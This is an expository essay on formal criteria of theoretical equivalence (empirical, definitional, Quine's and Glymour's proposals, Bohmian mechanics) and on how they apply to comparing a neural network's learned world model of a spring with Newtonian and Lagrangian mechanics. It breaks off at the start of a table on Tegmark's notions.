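# Formal criteria for when an AI's world model matches a human scientific theory

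## Theories, their models and the world models of AI systems

Two scientific theories are theoretically equivalent if they have the same content, even if they differ in vocabulary, mathematics or the objects they mention. Logicians have had exact criteria for equivalence since the middle of the twentieth century, but philosophers of science still argue over which is right. The question of equivalence now also comes up for artificial intelligence. A neural network trained on data from some part of the world can form internal states that represent it. Those states, with the rules by which they change, are the network's world model. Nobody writes a world model down in advance, so people have to find out after training whether it matches human scientists' theory of the same domain.

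Suppose an engineer records the position of a weight bouncing on a spring at regular intervals, trains a network to predict the next position from the earlier ones, and finds the predictions accurate to many decimal places. Physics already has a theory of springs, and the engineer wants to know whether the network contains that theory in other symbols or a different theory that happens to give the same predictions.

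### An easy case and a hard one

Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687, and Andrew Motte's English translation appeared in 1729. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, treats the two as an easy case of theoretical equivalence, because hardly anyone would call the translation a new physical theory. The words differ, but each Latin statement has an English counterpart and the mathematics is the same.

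The hard case is a change in the mathematics itself. Newton's method with the spring is to name the force on the weight. If x is the distance of the weight from its rest point, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring, the force is −kx, and Newton's second law, F = ma, gives ma = −kx. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange introduced a different method. It starts from a single function of the weight's position and its velocity v, which physicists now call the Lagrangian. For the spring, this is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the spring:

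L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The equation of motion then follows from one general rule, that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v over time equals ∂L/∂x. Here ∂L/∂v is mv, whose rate of change is ma, and ∂L/∂x is −kx. This gives ma = −kx again, without starting from a force.

Weatherall concludes that whether Lagrange had a new theory depends on what one takes the content of a physical theory to be. Lagrange's version leaves out the subject of mechanics if that subject is the forces bodies exert on one another, but leaves out nothing if it is how bodies move. Physicists have taken both sides in comparable cases. Heinrich Hertz set out two pictures of mechanics that agreed in all their observable consequences, but held that they suggested different conceptions of the physical world. John von Neumann argued that Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics were equivalent, although they look nothing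 alike on paper. A similar dispute over Lagrangian mechanics and the closely related Hamiltonian mechanics continues.

### A theory as sentences and as models

An exact criterion requires an exact account of what a theory is, and philosophers have offered two. The syntactic view came mainly from the Vienna Circle and dominated the first half of the twentieth century. It takes a theory to be a set of sentences with a vocabulary and axioms. The vocabulary, which logicians call the signature, consists of the symbols specific to the theory: predicates for properties and relations, names for particular objects, and symbols for functions. The axioms are the theory's basic assertions, built from that vocabulary and from logical words such as "and", "not" and "every".

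A very small theory shows how this works. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, use one that amounts to the claim that there are exactly two kinds of thing. Its vocabulary has two predicates, P and Q, and it has four axioms:

- Something is P.
- Something is Q.
- Everything is P or Q.
- Nothing is both P and Q.

Further sentences follow from these four, for instance that at least two things exist.

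The model view, usually called the semantic view, became dominant in the 1960s and 1970s. It identifies a theory with a collection of mathematical structures. For a vocabulary like the one above, a structure is a non-empty set of objects together with a specification of which objects each predicate applies to. A structure in which every axiom is true is a model of the theory. The models of the two-kinds theory are therefore all the sets that split into two non-empty groups, one labelled P and the other Q. For example, a set of three objects a, b and c is a model if a and b are in group P and c is in group Q, but not if all three are in P, because the second axiom would then fail.

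Models that differ only in which objects they contain are isomorphic. More precisely, two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that each predicate applies to an object exactly when it applies to its partner. (If the vocabulary includes names and functions, the pairing must preserve those too.) The model just described is isomorphic to one in which the numbers 1 and 2 are P and 3 is Q, because a can be paired with 1, b with 2 and c with 3. It is not isomorphic to a model in which 1 is P while 2 and 3 are Q, because two objects are P in the first model and only one is in the second, so no pairing preserves the predicate. For a set of n objects, the theory has n − 1 non-isomorphic models, one for each possible size of group P.

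Real theories can be formalised either as sentences or as models, though it takes some work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) sets out Newtonian mechanics both ways. In the sentence approach, the logician Hans Hermes defined the ratio of two masses in a single long formula about bodies that collide and come to rest. In the model approach, Patrick Suppes and his colleagues defined a structure as a set of particles, a set of times, and functions that give each particle's position, its mass, the force each other particle exerts on it and the total force. A structure counts as Newtonian if it satisfies seven axioms. One of them is Newton's third law, f(p, q, t) = −f(q, p, t), meaning that at any time t, the force of q on p is equal and opposite to the force of p on q. Other defenders of the model view use state spaces, in which each relevant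 quantity has its own dimension and a history of the system is a path. The state space for a space capsule of known mass has nine dimensions, three each for position, velocity and acceleration.

Supporters of the model view wanted to free theories from any particular language. The axioms "if p then q" and "not p, or q" are different sentences but plainly express the same theory. Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, replies that this difficulty disappears once a theory includes all the consequences of its axioms. That leaves theories in different vocabularies, which he thinks are harder to compare using models alone than using sentences. In the two-kinds theory, for example, the three-object models that failed to match do match if P in one corresponds to Q in the other. Whether two structures are isomorphic thus depends on which predicate corresponds to which, and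 that is a fact about vocabulary. Lutz (2015), in *What Was the Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science About?*, reviewed forty years of this argument and found that language dependence was the only remaining disagreement, and that the supposed difference between the two views on it was illusory. If Lutz is right, the choice between the views is mostly one of convenience. It still affects whether an investigator needs sentences or structures to start a comparison, and a trained network supplies neither.

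### What a network has in place of axioms

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes on the way are its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model in terms of them. Let w be a state of the world, α the process of observation that turns it into data, f₁ the part of the network that turns data into activations, and g a simple function that reads a description off the activations. Let φ be the function that gives a person's own description of w, such as the position and velocity of the weight. The activations contain a world model if

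φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))),

at least to a good approximation. The route through the network and the route through human description then arrive at the same place. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), whose experiments include networks trained on orbits, uses a similar definition: a space of states, plus a map that assigns a state to each input. Both definitions are close to the state-space form of the model view. Neither mentions a sentence.

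Li and colleagues look inside the network because good predictions do not show that it has a world model. A programmer could write a table that lists the right board position for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe. The table would always be right, but it would be odd to say that it contained a model of the game.

The weight's velocity is a latent variable, meaning that it helps to explain the data but is not recorded in them. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) assume that latent variables z generate the observed data x. They count a network as having learned the world model if its internal representation of x equals T(z), where T belongs to an agreed class of simple transformations. If that class includes linear transformations, a network whose activations encode the sum and the difference of position and velocity would pass. The data alone do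 not settle which latent variables are the true ones. Position and velocity determine everything the weight will do, but so do the size of its swing and the point it has reached in its cycle, and any recording of positions fits both pairs equally well.

Researchers usually find such quantities with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a chosen quantity off the activations. The most common kind is linear, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as ŷ = g(Wh + b). Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and g is a fixed final step, which changes nothing for a quantity such as velocity. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the quantity is decodable from the activations.

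Decodable is a weak property, as the spring makes clear. The positions of an ideal frictionless weight at equal intervals obey the rule

next position = c × present position − previous position,

where c is a constant that depends on the stiffness, the mass and the interval. A network could predict perfectly with two stored numbers and that one rule. A linear probe would nevertheless find the velocity in it, because velocity is a weighted sum of the last two positions. It would find the force as well, since the force is only the position times −k. A linear probe for energy would fail, because energy depends on squares, and a more flexible probe would succeed by doing the squaring itself. None of these results bears on whether the network is Newtonian or Lagrangian.

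Li and colleagues add conditions for such cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function computes the same quantity from the raw input, so the velocity in the spring network does not count. This condition excludes more than one might expect because, by a theorem of Floris Takens that they cite, 2n + 1 successive observations of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the full state of a system with n dimensions. A world model is emergent only if no simple function computes it from the output either. It is causal if changing it changes the output in the way the description predicts. Their example is a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

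Barez and colleagues warn that, without a causal test, a probe may pick up information that later layers never use. Even when the network does use the information, finding it with a probe may reveal little about how well the network can act on it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a network that plans how to push a block into place. Linear probes recovered the state of the scene about equally well from all four, accounting for 89 or 90 per cent of its variation, but success rates on the task ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

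The greater difficulty for comparing theories is the form of a probe's output, which is a set of values for a quantity the investigator chose beforehand. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a standard probe yields a concept such as *cat*, not a whole claim such as "the cat sat on the mat". Probes for whole claims exist, but researchers usually have to train one for each claim, so the method will not find a claim that nobody thought to look for. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) similarly objects that probing produces no symbolic description that people could analyse separately or compare between systems.

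A criterion made for theories therefore cannot be applied to a network until someone extracts a theory from it. On the sentence view, the investigator must decide which patterns of activation count as predicates and which regularities among them count as axioms. On the model view, the investigator could instead collect the paths that the activations trace as the network runs and treat these as its models, but must still decide which relations among the activations matter and which are accidents of the hardware or the training run. Different choices can give different theories. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem that several descriptions may fit one network's behaviour, and they warn that a simplified stand-in for a network can reproduce its outputs by a different internal algorithm. A verdict of "same theory" or "different theory" applies first to what the investigator extracted.

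### Notational variants, and criteria that are too strict or too loose

A notational variant of a theory differs from it only in how it expresses its content. The Latin and English versions of the *Principia* are notational variants, and the engineer wants to know whether the network's account of the spring is a notational variant of the physicist's. Philosophers often use the phrase without defining it, and this definition helps only to the extent that we can separate content from expression. The formal criteria are attempts to make that separation exact, and they can go wrong in two ways.

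A criterion is too strict if it separates theories that have the same content. One example is the criterion that two theories are the same only if they have exactly the same models. A theory of objects standing in a line can use the relation "less than" or the relation "less than or equal to". Barrett and Halvorson describe the two resulting theories as intuitively equivalent, and one can define either relation from the other using "equals". But a structure for one vocabulary is not a structure for the other, so the theories share no models and the criterion wrongly treats them as different.

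A criterion is too loose if it counts different theories as equivalent. Halvorson gives a counterexample to the criterion that two theories are equivalent whenever their models can be paired one to one. The first theory has an infinite list of basic statements p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and no axioms. The second has the same list and one more statement, q, with axioms by which q implies every statement on the list. Both have the same infinite number of models, so they meet the criterion. But in the second theory, q, if true, settles all the other basic statements. No consistent statement in the first theory can do that, because any statement mentions only finitely many items on the list and leaves the rest open, so q has no translation there.

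Both mistakes can also be made with networks. If the engineer requires activations to equal position and velocity exactly, a network that stores the same two quantities in different units will fail the test. If the engineer accepts any mapping from activations to physics, the test becomes uninformative. Barez and colleagues report a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, to any algorithm the investigator chooses.

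Anyone who calls a criterion too strict or too loose must already have a view about whether the theories being compared are equivalent. That judgement is easy for the *Principia* in translation and for "less than", but much harder for Newton and Lagrange. People who disagree about such a pair may reject each other's criteria for that reason alone. The main candidates from logic and philosophy are empirical, definitional, Morita and categorical equivalence. Machine-learning researchers use causal abstraction and the identifiability of latent variables in a similar way. Barrett and Halvorson hold that definitional equivalence is too strict and categorical equivalence too loose, and they place Morita equivalence between them.

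## Theories that make the same predictions

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they apply to the same situations and always make the same predictions about them. The definition covers everything anyone could observe, including the results of experiments that nobody will ever run. It also requires exact agreement, so two theories are not empirically equivalent if their predictions differ, even by less than any existing instrument can detect.

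Nearly everyone agrees that two theories must be empirically equivalent, meaning that they make the same predictions, to be theoretically equivalent. Weatherall uses Mercury's orbit to show why. Newton's theory of gravitation and general relativity make nearly the same predictions for planets far from the Sun, but their predictions for Mercury differ enough to detect with a telescope on Earth, and Mercury follows the orbit that general relativity predicts. Because astronomers can distinguish the two theories by observation, the theories cannot be two ways of making the same claims.

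### The argument that agreement is enough

In the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, several philosophers, including Hans Reichenbach, held that empirical equivalence is also sufficient. One argument for this rests on verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if observation or mathematical proof could verify it. It has three premises:

1. The content of a theory consists of its meaningful claims about the world.
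2. A claim about the world is meaningful only if observation could test it.
3. Empirically equivalent theories agree on every claim that observation could test.

It follows that empirically equivalent theories have the same content.

Reichenbach's work on geometry shows the appeal of this view. Surveyors can find the geometry of a surface by moving measuring rods across it. Reichenbach described how to assign almost any other geometry to the same surface by adding a universal force that distorts every rod by the amount needed. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, notes that neither Reichenbach nor his critics thought the resulting accounts described physically different worlds.

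The third premise is true by definition and the first is fairly harmless, so the argument depends on the second. In a milder version of the second premise, theoretical words can have meaning as long as observational words ultimately define them. "Gravitational field", for instance, might mean whatever makes massive bodies accelerate in a certain pattern. Theories that agree on all observations would then differ only in their definitions. But "massive body" and "accelerate" are theoretical words too, and Weatherall points out that there may be no vocabulary free of theory.

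In the 1970s Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine both argued that empirical equivalence is not enough to make two theories the same. Glymour, a scientific realist, held that theories make claims about the world beyond their observable consequences. If two theories agree on every observation but contradict each other about the rest, at most one is true, so they cannot be the same.

A verificationist can answer that the contradiction may be merely verbal. Quine gives a clear case in his 1975 paper "On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World", where he swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a statement of modern physics. The predictions stay the same because neither word appears in reports of observations. The new version contradicts the old one, since it now includes the sentence "electrons consist of atoms", but Quine agreed with the layman that only the names have changed. Adeel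 (2015), in *Evolution of Quine's Thinking on the Thesis of Underdetermination*, recounts that Quine wanted a relation "stronger than empirical equivalence and weaker than logical equivalence". Quine proposed that two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and some systematic replacement of predicates, such as swapping "electron" and "molecule" back, turns one into a logical equivalent of the other.

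The replacement test is too loose, as Barrett and Halvorson show in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* with two small theories that use the predicates P and Q. In the first, exactly one thing exists, and it is both P and Q. In the second, exactly one thing exists, and it is P but may or may not be Q. Replacing "P" with "P and Q" turns the second theory into the first, so the test counts them as equivalent despite this difference. Their repair requires translations in both directions that undo each other, which brings Quine's test close to Glymour's proposal, definitional equivalence.

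Quine was less sure that there are real rivals that no replacement could reconcile. He thought of a theory's predictions as conditionals of the form "given these observations here, expect that observation there." If a theory has finitely many such consequences, a scientist can list them, and no empirically equivalent theory will contradict the list. If there are infinitely many, a finite theory may need extra material to imply them all, and different scientists could choose different material. Even then, a replacement that reconciles their theories might exist without anyone finding it. The philosopher Eric Johannesson thinks that, on Quine's definition, it is still an open question whether such rivals exist. Quine later suggested respelling the disputed terms so that both theories could be true, then returned to the view that only one is.

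### Bohmian and standard quantum mechanics

Standard quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics are the best-known candidate for a real pair of this kind. Louis de Broglie discovered Bohmian mechanics in 1927, and David Bohm rediscovered it in 1952. Both theories describe a particle with a wave function ψ that changes according to Schrödinger's equation. In the standard theory, a particle in most states has no definite position until someone measures it. The measurement gives a random position with probability density |ψ|², and the wave function collapses to fit the result.

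In Bohmian mechanics the particle always has a definite position Q, and the wave function guides it. For a single particle of mass m without spin, the guiding equation is

dQ/dt = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

with the right-hand side taken at the point Q. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ∇ψ is the rate at which ψ changes from place to place, and Im picks out the imaginary part. Nothing collapses and nothing happens by chance, because the wave function and the position at one time determine all later positions. The two theories thus disagree about what particles are like and about whether the world is deterministic.

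Their predictions agree for two reasons. One is the quantum equilibrium hypothesis, which states that when experimenters prepare many systems with the same wave function, the particles' positions have the distribution |ψ|². If that holds at one time, the guiding equation ensures that it holds at every later time, so both theories give the same statistics for measurements of position. The other is that Bohmians treat every measurement as ultimately a measurement of position. To measure an atom's spin, for example, an experimenter sends the atom through a magnet that deflects it up or down, then looks at where it lands. *Comments on some recently proposed experiments that should distinguish Bohmian mechanics* concludes from this that no experiment can distinguish the theories.

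Boström (2015), in *Is Bohmian Mechanics an empirically adequate theory?*, stresses that the agreement between Bohmian and standard quantum mechanics depends on the equilibrium hypothesis and on how precisely one models the measuring process. Antony Valentini has shown that if the hypothesis is slightly wrong, the predictions may differ by a small but measurable amount. Bohmians claim agreement only where standard quantum mechanics makes an unambiguous prediction. Norton does not count the theories as strictly equivalent, because Bohm's wave function never collapses and the part that standard theory discards has a minute chance of producing a visible effect. Bohm compared that chance to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze. Norton replies that physicists could once have dismissed the differences between thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of heat in the same way, but those differences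 proved observable in systems other than kettles.

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to say what a theory predicts. In 2025 Sharoglazova and colleagues reported an experiment on light in a pair of coupled waveguides, including a region that a classical particle would not have the energy to enter. They inferred the particles' speed by using the rate of transfer between the waveguides as a clock. *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis, 2025) maintains that this speed matches the guiding equation where the wave travels freely but not where it only decays. In a steadily decaying wave ∇ψ/ψ has no imaginary part, so the Bohmian speed is zero. *The measured speed in the evanescent regime reflects the spatial decay* (2025) replies that the measured speed describes how the wave function decays in space, not how a particle moves. On the question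 of empirical equivalence, the critics have the better case. Given the equilibrium hypothesis, Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics predict the same distribution of light in the waveguides, and the dispute is over whether a number calculated from that distribution should be called a speed.

Comparing predictions therefore requires a language that is neutral between the theories. "Where the atom lands" works for Bohmian and standard quantum mechanics, but a neutral description is not always available. In Weatherall's examples, Newtonian gravitation seems unable to describe what happens near a black hole, and classical physics seems unable to describe a measurement of an electron's spin. He thinks it fair to call each of these theories empirically inequivalent to its successor, but warns against inferring inequivalence merely from a difference in description, since a systematic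 translation may exist, as it does for spin and position.

### Norton's argument and the replies

The need for translation led Norton to suspect that the standard examples of empirically equivalent rivals are not rivals. He argued in 2008 that proving two theories have the same observable consequences requires a manageable description of those consequences. That description will normally use each theory's central theoretical terms, since the terms would be idle if it could do without them. A proof short enough for a journal article must then match the structure of one theory to that of the other. If the match is complete, the theories translate into each other without loss. If one theory has something left over, the other predicts the same observations without it, so the extra part is probably surplus structure. In both cases, Norton concludes, the two are strong candidates for being variants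 of one theory.

A later chapter by Norton, *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, applies this to early seventeenth-century astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at rest, while Tycho Brahe put the Earth at rest. Subtracting the Earth's motion from the motion of every body in Copernicus's system gives Tycho's system, with all relative positions unchanged. As long as astronomers consider only relative positions, "at rest" has no factual meaning. Newton's physics later made which body is at rest a meaningful question by introducing forces, and the answer favoured Copernicus.

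Norton claims only that we cannot rule out that such pairs are variants of the same theory. He takes no side on Bohm's theory, where a traditionalist can treat the particle's position before measurement as surplus and a Bohmian can insist that it is real. Norton also excludes contrived rivals, such as a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC complete with fossils. Its proponents must use the ancient past of ordinary geology to work out which fossils there should be, and then deny that this past happened, although the fossils are good evidence for it.

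Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, contrast Norton's view with that of Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who had argued that distinct theories can never safely be treated as equivalent, because new instruments and new background theories change what people can observe. For example, if one theory is standard physics and another adds an undetectable dragon in a garage, the dragon is superfluous by Norton's reasoning, but by Laudan and Leplin's, a future instrument might detect it.

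Frost-Arnold and Magnus accept neither policy as a general rule. In 1905 Einstein treated a magnet moving past a conductor and a conductor moving past a magnet as the same situation, and they think he was right. But he had to give up absolute motion to do so, which the formalism did not require. They advise against merging two theories if there is evidence that future instruments could detect the difference, as there was for neutrinos before the first detectors, or if the extra posits help scientists develop the theory.

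Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, uses one of Norton's own examples against him. Hendrik Lorentz explained electricity and magnetism with an ether that has a state of rest. Norton calls this state surplus because special relativity makes the same predictions as the mature version of Lorentz's theory without it. Bradley argues that Lorentz's theory needs the state of rest, even though it is undetectable. Deleting absolute rest from Newton's theory of gravitation leaves a working theory with the same predictions, but deleting it from Lorentz's theory leaves a space and time in which Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism cannot hold for every uniformly moving observer. To get to Einstein's theory, one must also change what it means for two events to be simultaneous. Bradley's objection to Norton's step about surplus structure is serious, because one theory's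 success without a posit does not show that another theory can drop it. The objection does not affect Norton's case for theories that translate into each other without loss.

### Three grades of agreement for a network

Nobody can observe everything a network would predict, so an engineer has to rely on tests. Suppose the network that predicts the weight on a spring learned from swings of up to 1 centimetre, recorded to one part in a thousand. If it also predicts new recordings of the same kind, it agrees with physics on the training range. The philosopher John Worrall calls a match with the available data "data equivalence", and distinguishes it from the much stronger empirical equivalence. Different force laws can easily be data equivalent. Over the training range, the forces −kx and −kx(1 + 0.0001x²), where x is in centimetres, differ by at most one part in ten thousand, too little for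 the recordings to show. At 30 centimetres they differ by 9 per cent.

Testing the network at 30 centimetres would check a second grade of match, agreement under new conditions. Passing would rule out this rival, but not one that differs from physics only at 50 centimetres. It also would not show that the network works as physics does, because networks have predicted planetary orbits accurately without using Newton's law of gravitation.

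The third grade is agreement under interventions, in which someone changes the spring or the weight itself. In the rule that gives the weight's next position from its last two, the constant c is 2cos(τ√(k/m)), where τ is the time between recordings. A network that has stored the right c will predict swings of any size. If the engineer doubles the mass, however, c changes and the network's predictions become wrong. A better network could calculate the new c from three successive positions, but only after the new weight has moved. With Newton's theory, the engineer can calculate the new c beforehand, from the mass alone. A network whose only inputs are positions can't do this because it never receives the mass.

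The philosophers' notion requires all three grades to hold exactly. For a written theory, an intervention is another situation the theory covers, with starting conditions of the kind in Quine's conditionals. For a network, interventions need a separate test, because the network may have no input for the thing that changes. The engineer could restrict the comparison to the motion of one weight on one spring, and the network might then pass. But theories that agree within a narrow domain may disagree about forces, as those of Copernicus and Tycho do.

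A network computes with numbers of limited precision, so it can match a theory's predictions only approximately. Agreement within a tolerance is not transitive. If network A is within 1 per cent of network B, and B is within 1 per cent of the physicist's theory, A may still be almost 2 per cent away from the theory and fail the same test. Approximate agreement therefore cannot sort theories into groups with the same content, as a criterion of equivalence should.

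Norton infers that two theories have similar structure from a proof that they make the same predictions. A test is not a proof, however long it is, so this argument does not make a good test score evidence of a shared theory. To prove that a network's predictions match those of Newton's theory in every situation, someone would first need a manageable description of everything the network predicts. That would mean extracting a theory from the network, and Norton's argument, along with Bradley's objection to it, would then apply to the extracted theory.

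## Theories that can define each other's terms

Glymour wanted a relation between theories that was stronger than empirical equivalence, so he adopted definitional equivalence, which logicians already used. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each can define the other's terms and adding these definitions to each theory produces two logically equivalent theories.

Definitional equivalence builds on logical equivalence, which requires two theories to have exactly the same models or, equivalently, exactly the same consequences. A long list of axioms can be logically equivalent to a short one in the same symbols. But theories in different vocabularies cannot be logically equivalent, which is why the requirement proved too strict for "less than" and "less than or equal to". Definitional equivalence instead lets each theory add definitions of the other's terms, so that both have the same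 vocabulary, and requires the extended theories to be logically equivalent.

### Building the criterion

The two theories of objects in a line are small enough to work through completely. The strict theory has the symbol < and three axioms:

- Nothing is less than itself.
- If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
- If x and y are different, then x < y or y < x.

The non-strict theory has the symbol ≤ and three axioms of its own:

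- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- For any x and y, x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

An explicit definition is a sentence that gives the exact conditions under which a new symbol applies, using only the old vocabulary. The strict theory can define ≤ like this:

∀x∀y (x ≤ y ↔ (x < y ∨ x = y))

In words, for every x and y, x ≤ y if and only if x is less than y or x is the same as y. The general form for a predicate p that relates n objects is

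∀x₁…∀xₙ (p(x₁, …, xₙ) ↔ φ(x₁, …, xₙ)),

where φ is any formula in the old vocabulary.

Definitions of names and function symbols must also meet an admissibility condition. The definition of a name c has the form ∀x (x = c ↔ ψ(x)), meaning that c is the one thing that satisfies ψ. Since a name has to stand for exactly one thing, the theory must already imply that exactly one thing satisfies ψ. The strict theory cannot define a name for "the first object", because some of its models, such as the integers in their usual order, have no first object. For a function symbol, the theory must imply that the definition gives exactly one value for each input.

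Group theory meets these conditions. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements, as addition combines integers. The operation is associative, meaning that (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). The group has an identity element e, which leaves every element it combines with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give e. Barrett and Halvorson compare a version of the theory whose vocabulary includes e with a version that has a symbol for inverses instead. The first version can define the inverse of x as the y for which x·y = e and y·x = e. The second can define e as the x for which z·x = z and x·z = z for every z. In each case, the axioms imply that exactly one element fits the definition.

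A definitional extension of a theory is the theory plus one explicit definition for each new symbol, with every admissibility condition met. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each has a definitional extension to their combined vocabulary and the two extensions are logically equivalent. For the orders, the non-strict theory needs a definition of <:

∀x∀y (x < y ↔ (x ≤ y ∧ x ≠ y))

Both extended theories now use both symbols, and it remains to show that each implies everything in the other.

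The strict axioms and the definition of ≤ together imply all three non-strict axioms. If x ≤ y and y ≤ x held for different objects, then x < y and y < x would both hold, and hence x < x, which the axioms rule out. If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then either both steps are strict and x < z follows, or one of them is an identity and x ≤ z follows immediately. Any two objects are identical or comparable, so x ≤ y or y ≤ x. The definition of < also follows. If x ≤ y and x ≠ y, then x < y. Conversely, if x < y, then x ≤ y, and x ≠ y because < never holds between an object and itself.

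In the other direction, x < x would require x ≠ x, so nothing is less than itself. If x < y and y < z, then x ≤ z. If x and z were the same, x ≤ y and y ≤ x would make x and y the same, which x < y rules out, so x < z. Different objects are comparable because x ≤ y or y ≤ x always holds. Finally, every object is ≤ itself, so x ≤ y holds exactly when x < y or x = y, which is the definition of ≤. The two theories are therefore definitionally equivalent.

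The definitions must also fit together. The strict theory could instead define x ≤ y as "y < x or x = y", which reverses the order, and all the non-strict axioms would still follow. But if the non-strict theory keeps its definition of <, the two definitions together make x < y imply y < x, so no line with more than one object satisfies both extended theories. Equivalence requires only that some pair of definitions fits.

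Lutz and Walsh (2023), in *A Theory Satisfying a Strong Version of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, give two examples with the integers. The theory of all true sentences about the integers with addition is definitionally equivalent to the theory of all true sentences about the integers with subtraction, since x − y is the z for which z + y = x, and x + y is x − ((y − y) − y). The corresponding theories of addition and multiplication are not equivalent, because neither operation can be defined from the other.

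### Why definitions add no content

A definitional extension, in Barrett and Halvorson's phrase, "says no more" than the original theory. They cite three theorems in support.

Each model of the original theory expands to a model of the definitional extension in exactly one way. For example, if the extension defines "less than or equal to" using "less than", the facts about "less than" in a model determine the facts about "less than or equal to".

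The extension also has no new consequences in the old vocabulary, so adding ≤ to the strict theory lets us prove nothing new about <. This property would not be enough by itself. If someone adds the predicate "red" to the strict theory with no axioms about it, nothing new follows about <, but the enlarged theory can now express the claim that something is red, and the same line of objects can have many patterns of red.

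The remaining theorem is that every formula of a definitional extension can be translated into an equivalent formula in the old vocabulary, which rules out additions like "red". For example, "for every x there is a different y with x ≤ y" becomes "for every x there is a y with x < y".

The theorem about models can also show that a term *cannot* be defined. A 1-kilogram weight on a spring of stiffness 4 newtons per metre moves exactly like a 2-kilogram weight on a spring of stiffness 8, because the motion depends only on the ratio k/m. In a theory that describes only positions and times, one model covers both cases, and it can be expanded with a mass of either 1 or 2, so the theory has no definition of mass. If the theory extracted from the engineer's network contains only positions and the constant c, it is not definitionally equivalent to Newton's theory with separate masses and stiffnesses.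 It could at best match a reduced version that has only the ratio.

Definitions also yield two-way translations like those that repaired Quine's test. Suppose F rewrites the formulas of one theory in the vocabulary of the other, and G rewrites them back. Barrett and Halvorson prove that if two theories are definitionally equivalent, there are such translations for which each theory proves that a formula is equivalent to its round trip:

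φ ↔ GF(φ)

A sentence translated into the other theory and back need not return in the same words. Conversely, two theories that can be translated into each other and back are definitionally equivalent, provided they share no symbols. The proviso is needed because theories that share symbols can contradict each other. Suppose that in one theory exactly one thing exists and it is P, and that in another exactly one thing exists and it is not P. Replacing "P" with "not P" translates each into the other and back, but no consistent theory extends both, so they are not definitionally equivalent. Renaming P as Q in one of them makes them definitionally equivalent.

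Logicians usually rename shared symbols before they compare theories. This makes sense for networks too, because the investigator chose the extracted theory's symbols, and labeling an activation pattern with the physicist's letter does not make it the physicist's quantity. After renaming, though, the criterion does not depend on what either theory is about.

### Glymour's case and its limits

Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, explains the intuition behind Glymour's proposal, which is that two empirically equivalent theories are the same if they have the same expressive resources, so that people can state anything about the world equally well in either. This suits a realist such as Glymour, who wants a criterion that preserves a theory's claims about what nobody can observe. It also naturally extends the easy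 case of the *Principia*, with explicit definitions in place of a Latin dictionary. And it lets scientists choose which terms to take as basic, which seems right for < and ≤.

The proposal is stated only for first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over objects but not over sets of objects. Physicists rarely write their theories in first-order logic. Weatherall adds that some of the mathematics they use, such as topology, apparently has no first-order axioms.

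Glymour knew this and worked with models instead. If two first-order theories are definitionally equivalent, adding the defined symbols to a model of either theory and dropping the original ones gives a model of the other. Reversing the steps recovers the original model. Glymour asked for something similar in physics. Each model of one theory should determine a unique model of the other, and the quantities in each model should be definable from those in its partner. He claimed only that equivalent theories must meet this condition, and used it to argue that two forms of Newtonian gravitation, one with a gravitational force and one with curved spacetime, are not equivalent.

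Whether Lagrange's version of the spring meets the condition depends on exactly how the theory is stated. If the theory requires L to be ½mv² − ½kx², then the mass and stiffness determine L, and L determines them, since m is the rate at which ∂L/∂v changes with v and −k is the rate at which ∂L/∂x changes with x. The models match one to one, and the condition holds. If the theory instead allows any L that gives the right motion, the condition fails, because L + 5 gives the same equation of motion as L, so one Newtonian model corresponds to many Lagrangian ones.

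The meaning of "definable" is also unclear outside first-order logic. Weatherall points out that Glymour did not make the notion precise for physical quantities, and doubts there is one natural way to do it. Several notions of definability coincide in first-order logic, but the theorems that show this fail in many other logics.

The other limit arises even in first-order logic. An explicit definition can introduce a new predicate, name or function for objects that a theory already has, but not a new kind of object. A geometry whose only objects are points is therefore not definitionally equivalent to one whose only objects are lines, although mathematicians treat them as versions of the same geometry.

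### Tegmark's four observers

In *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2026) places definitional equivalence at the top of a scale of four notions. He compares single structures, each made up of one or more particular sets with particular functions and relations, whereas Glymour compared theories. Tegmark imagines an observer who lives in a world that such a structure describes and can measure the values of its functions. The more the observer can do with these measurements, the more structures become indistinguishable.

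| Notion | Two structures are equivalent if | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
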